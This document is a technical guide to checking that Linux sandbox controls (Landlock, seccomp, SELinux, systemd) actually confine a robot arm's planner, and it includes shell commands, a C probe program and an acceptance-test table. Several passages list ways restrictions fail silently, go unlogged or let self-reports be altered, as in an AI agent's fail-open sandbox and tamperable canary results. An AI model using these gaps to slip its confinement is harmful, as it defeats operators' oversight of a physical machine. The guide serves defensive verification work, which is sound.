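According to OpenParallax's *Linux*, the agent uses its Landlock library's OnlyAvailable setting. With this setting, the library applies no restrictions and reports no error if the kernel lacks Landlock. The library also skips any path that does not exist. This is safe because each path on its list grants access, so skipping one can only reduce the agent's access.

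OpenParallax's diagnostic command can also mislead an operator. It may print "landlock v4 (filesystem + network)", but "network" means only that the kernel supports network rules. OpenParallax has not yet implemented these rules for its agent on Linux, so Landlock does not limit the agent's connections.

Restrictions can fail silently even on a recent kernel. OSV's *GHSA-vv6c-69r6-chg9* (2024) describes a bug in the Go-Landlock library. Versions from January to October 2024 did not apply the TCP restrictions that programs requested in the library's recommended best-effort mode. File restrictions still worked, so a test that only tried to read a forbidden file would have passed.

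### Starting anyway or refusing to start

OpenParallax's *Sandbox* states that the agent fails open, meaning that it starts without its restrictions if the sandbox is unavailable. Sandlock fails closed. According to Wang and Zheng, it refuses to run on a kernel with a Landlock version below 6, and its "check" command reports which features the kernel supports.

Failing open is defensible for a program that people would reasonably run without a sandbox. The developer of a photo viewer, for example, does not know which kernels its users have, and partial protection is better than none. Salaün recommends best effort for this reason. The Docs.rs documentation for Landlock's Rust library similarly says that developers should test on a kernel where the library reports the status "FullyEnforced", but that a deployed application should at most log a missing feature.

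That advice does not suit the planner, because the restrictions are what make it acceptable to run the planner near an arm. The administrator also chooses the robot's kernel, so an unsupported kernel is a mistake the administrator can correct. If the planner refuses to start, the arm stays still with its brake set. The gateway is a harder case if the arm may be holding a load when the gateway restarts. A gateway that cannot apply its own restrictions could start in a reduced mode that accepts only stop commands.

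### Searching the loaded policy

On a machine with SELinux, the operator can ask which domains have access to the arm's port:

```
# sesearch -A -t arm_device_t -c chr_file -p open,read,write,append,ioctl,map
allow armgate_t arm_device_t:chr_file { getattr ioctl open read write };
```

According to ManKier's *sesearch* page, the command searches the running policy unless the operator names a file, and its -p option finds rules with at least one of the listed permissions. With the example policy, the search should return only one line. The same search for arm_rawusb_t should return nothing, and a search for permission to write to CAN sockets should return only the gateway's domain.

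A rule in the results may name an attribute instead of a single domain, in which case `seinfo -a NAME -x` lists the domains with that attribute. A rule may also depend on a Boolean, a switch that an administrator can change without loading a new policy, so a rule that is off now could be turned on later and allow access to the arm.

This search is still necessary even with neverallow rules, because the loaded policy contains no evidence that anyone checked them. Red Hat's *Information Gathering Tools* explains that the compiler checks these rules but does not store them in the finished policy. Its example machine has 262,796 allow rules and no neverallow rules.

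A domain without access to the port might still be able to enter the gateway's domain. The tool set described in *sepolicy(8)* can search for such routes:

```
# sepolicy transition -s planner_t -t armgate_t
```

This should find no route. The operator should repeat it for the domains that technicians log in to.

The last step is to compare these results with the route inventory. For each device file on the list, `ls -lZL` shows its actual label. If the udev rule failed and the port has the distribution's general label, the search for arm_device_t will still show only the expected access, but no device will have that type. Some routes, such as the system console, have no label. To check the console, the operator can read /proc/consoles, which should not list the arm's port.

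### Looking at running processes

A policy search cannot find a descriptor that a process opened before the policy took effect. The kernel lists each process's open descriptors under /proc, and root can search them by device number:

```
# stat -L -c '%t:%T %n' /proc/[0-9]*/fd/* 2>/dev/null | grep '^bc:0 '
bc:0 /proc/812/fd/5
```

The stat command prints device numbers in hexadecimal, so the port's major number, 188, appears as bc. Process 812 should be the gateway, and the output should contain no other line. The search compares device numbers, so it also finds processes that opened the port through a second device file.

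Searching processes' open file descriptors misses memory mappings, files that only an io_uring ring holds open, and descriptors waiting in a socket for a process to receive them. Searching /proc/[0-9]*/maps for "gpiomem" finds processes that have mapped the GPIO registers. For the brake, `ip netns pids arm` lists the processes in the CAN bus's namespace, but not a process outside the namespace that received a socket from inside it.

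The planner's own restrictions appear in its status file:

```
# grep -E 'CapEff|NoNewPrivs|Seccomp' /proc/$(pidof planner)/status
CapEff:          0000000000000000
NoNewPrivs:      1
Seccomp:         2
Seccomp_filters: 7
```

A kernel patch archived by Openwall (2016) added the NoNewPrivs line. Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_seccomp(5)* (2025) directs readers to the Seccomp line for a process's mode. On that line, 0 means no seccomp, 1 means strict mode and 2 means at least one filter.

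A 2 in the Seccomp line of /proc/PID/status is weak evidence that the planner's restrictions are in force, because even a filter that allows every call produces it. systemd also installs filters for settings such as RestrictAddressFamilies=, so the line would still show 2 if the planner failed to install its own. The number of filters is more useful, provided the operator has recorded the correct number for this machine. Each thread has its own status file under /proc/PID/task, and all of these files should show the same seccomp values.

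The NoNewPrivs line is also not evidence for premise 2, that no other process can obtain or keep an open handle. A process with the flag can still receive descriptors over a socket, according to the kernel document mirrored as Missing Link Electronics' *no new privs*.

The operator should also check the planner's SELinux domain with `ps -eZ`, in case a technician started the planner by hand in the wrong domain.

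None of these lines shows Landlock's restrictions. The capability line can list a capability that Landlock blocks, because Landlock denies its use without removing it from the process's record. Salaün advises against relying on that record, since only attempting the operation shows whether Landlock denies it.

### Attempting what should fail

Each time its agent starts, OpenParallax runs canary probes, which attempt operations that the sandbox should block. *Canary Probe Verification* lists three for Linux. After applying the sandbox, the agent tries to read /etc/shadow (which holds encrypted passwords), write a file in /tmp, and start another process. It records each attempt as blocked, failed or skipped, where "failed" means the operation succeeded. The overall result is "verified" if at least one probe ran and none failed.

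The /tmp probe is useful because any account can normally write there, so a refusal probably comes from the sandbox. The /etc/shadow probe is much weaker because file permissions already stop ordinary accounts from reading that file, so the read would usually fail even without a sandbox.

OpenParallax does not count skipped probes against the result. In one of its examples, a machine running Linux 5.15 cannot restrict the network, skips the network probe and still reports "verified". Another example shows the network probe passing on Linux, although according to the same page, OpenParallax has not implemented that probe on Linux.

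The agent also reports on itself by writing the result to a file in a directory that the sandbox lets it change. An intruder who later takes over the agent can therefore alter the result. If the result is bad, the engine in the sample code only logs a warning.

It would be better for the arm's gateway to read the planner's status file itself and refuse movements if a line is wrong, much as ContractWarden reads back its rules before a task runs. The gateway should do this when the first request arrives, because the planner connects to it before installing its filter. The SELinux policy must let the gateway read that file.

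For the robot, an engineer can write a small probe program and run it in the planner's service in place of the planner, under the same account and settings:

```
static void expect(const char *name, int result, int wanted)
{
    int err = result < 0 ? errno : 0;

    printf("%s %s: %s\n", err == wanted ? "PASS" : "FAIL",
           name, err ? strerror(err) : "succeeded");
}

expect("serial port", open("/dev/arm", O_RDWR | O_NOCTTY), ENOENT);
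expect("CAN socket", socket(AF_CAN, SOCK_RAW, CAN_RAW), EAFNOSUPPORT);
expect("user namespace", unshare(CLONE_NEWUSER), EPERM);
expect("gateway", connect_to("/run/armgate/request.sock"), 0);
```

The program file needs the same SELinux type as the planner's, or the program will not run in planner_t. Each line gives the exact error that the expected control returns. For example, the private /dev makes the port appear not to exist, so a "permission denied" error would mean that the private /dev is missing and another control blocked the access.

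The last line checks an operation that should succeed. Wang and Zheng's tests of Sandlock also pair refused operations with permitted ones, so that a broken test program cannot pass by failing at everything. For the CAN line, the engineer should confirm that the gateway's service can create the socket, because a kernel without CAN support returns the same error as the restriction.

This program tests the service's settings but not the filter that the planner installs later. A special build of the planner can test the filter by installing it and then trying to create a socket. The kernel should kill the planner when it tries.

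If a probe attempts a forbidden operation and succeeds, the restriction is not working. A refusal proves only that the kernel blocked one operation, attempted in one way by one process at that moment. The probe does not test the logger, another route to the same device, or the planner after its next restart.

### What denial logs reveal

A denial in the log is evidence that a rule was active for a particular process. An empty log is much weaker evidence, because every mechanism can refuse access without recording it:

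- SELinux does not log denials that match a dontaudit rule, which policy writers use to silence harmless ones. `sesearch --dontaudit -s planner_t` lists these rules.
- Seccomp logs every action except ALLOW if the program installs its filter with a logging flag, according to Arch Linux's copy of the manual. The administrator can still exclude particular actions. The planner's filter returns an error when the planner tries to open a file, and the example code does not set the flag, so these attempts leave no record.
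- Landlock lets a program mark files as "quiet" from version 10 onwards, which keeps denials for them out of the audit log. Salaün notes that the kernel's tracepoints, a separate debugging facility, still report them.

When a seccomp filter kills the planner, the exit status is SIGSYS, according to the Linux kernel documentation. The service manager then logs status 31/SYS, which distinguishes a kill by the filter from an ordinary crash.

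The operator can test the logs by running the probe program and looking for the denials it should have caused. If a probe was blocked but not logged, a real attempt would not be logged either.

The pattern of denials matters more than their number. A single denied read of a time zone file after a library update probably means the policy needs a new rule. If the planner tries to open the serial port, then the raw USB entry and then a CAN socket, the operator should stop the planner and find out why.

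If any process other than the gateway opened the arm's port, that would disprove the claim that only the gateway can command the arm, but denial logs don't record successful accesses. An SELinux auditallow rule for the port logs each time a process is allowed to open it. Normally there should be one entry each time the gateway starts.

### After a change to the machine

A kernel update doesn't change what the planner's Landlock ruleset restricts, so the ruleset may omit rights that the new kernel can restrict. For example, the sample ruleset in Salaün's guide for Linux 7.0 leaves UDP unrestricted, while the one in the Linux kernel documentation for version 7.2 covers it.

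A kernel update can also disable Landlock if the new kernel's configuration leaves it out of the list of active modules. Landlock then stays off until somebody adds it to the boot options. When it is on, the kernel log should contain the line "landlock: Up and running", but this shows only that programs can use Landlock, not that the planner does.

If somebody misspells a setting in a service file, systemd logs a warning, ignores the line and starts the service without that restriction. It does the same with settings newer than the installed version of systemd. The command `systemd-analyze verify` reports such lines before the service starts.

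| Change | What may go wrong | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| New kernel | Landlock is off, or its ruleset omits newer rights; a seccomp deny list omits new calls | Active modules, Landlock version, all probes |
| New or replaced device | It has a general label or group, or adds a second route | Route inventory, label, policy search |
| Changed service file | systemd ignores a line, or the old process is still running | Verification command, restart, status file |
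| New policy module | A rule grants access through an attribute | Policy search, permissive domains |
| Updated sandbox library | It no longer applies a restriction | Probes for files and for the network |

### An acceptance test for the arm

The engineer should run this test on the software image the robot will normally use, after an ordinary restart. They should disconnect the motors' power and support the arm in case the brake releases. A second computer records the arm's serial line and the CAN bus, because the robot's own logs come from the software under test.

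| Premise | Check | Pass | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No other process can open an executor | Search the loaded policy for access to the arm's port and for writing to CAN sockets; check the port's label and list permissive domains | Only armgate_t has access, and no domain is permissive | Proves the premise for these two routes, if the kernel enforces the policy correctly |
| 2. No other process can obtain or keep an open handle | Search every process's descriptors and mappings after all services have started, and again after an hour's work | Only the gateway appears | Can refute, not prove |
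| 3. No second route has the same effect | Stop the gateway and leave everything else running for an hour | The second computer records no bytes to the arm and no brake commands | Can refute, not prove |
| 4. No request leads to a forbidden command | Send the gateway requests on both sides of each limit | It refuses every request beyond a limit, and the second computer records no command for it | Can refute, not prove |
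| 5. No confined process can alter the kernel or the policy | From the planner's service, try to create a user namespace and load a harmless kernel module | Both attempts fail with a permission error | Can refute, not prove |

The first check can provide proof because it searches every rule in the policy. The search of descriptors is complete only for the moment when it runs, since a process could receive a descriptor later.

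Stopping the gateway for the third check also releases the motors' enable pin, so the gateway's hold on the pin cannot hide a missing rule. Another route may still exist even if no process uses it during an hour without activity, so the engineer should also probe each route in the inventory while the gateway is stopped.

The fourth check uses joint 2, which may turn to 90 degrees at up to 40 degrees per second. The gateway should accept a target of 90,000 thousandths of a degree and refuse 90,001. It should accept a speed of 40,000 thousandths of a degree per second and refuse 40,001. It should also refuse messages of 15 and 17 bytes. The test includes valid requests because a gateway that refuses everything would otherwise pass. A 16-byte message has 2^128 possible values, which is too many to test, so somebody still has to review the gateway's code.
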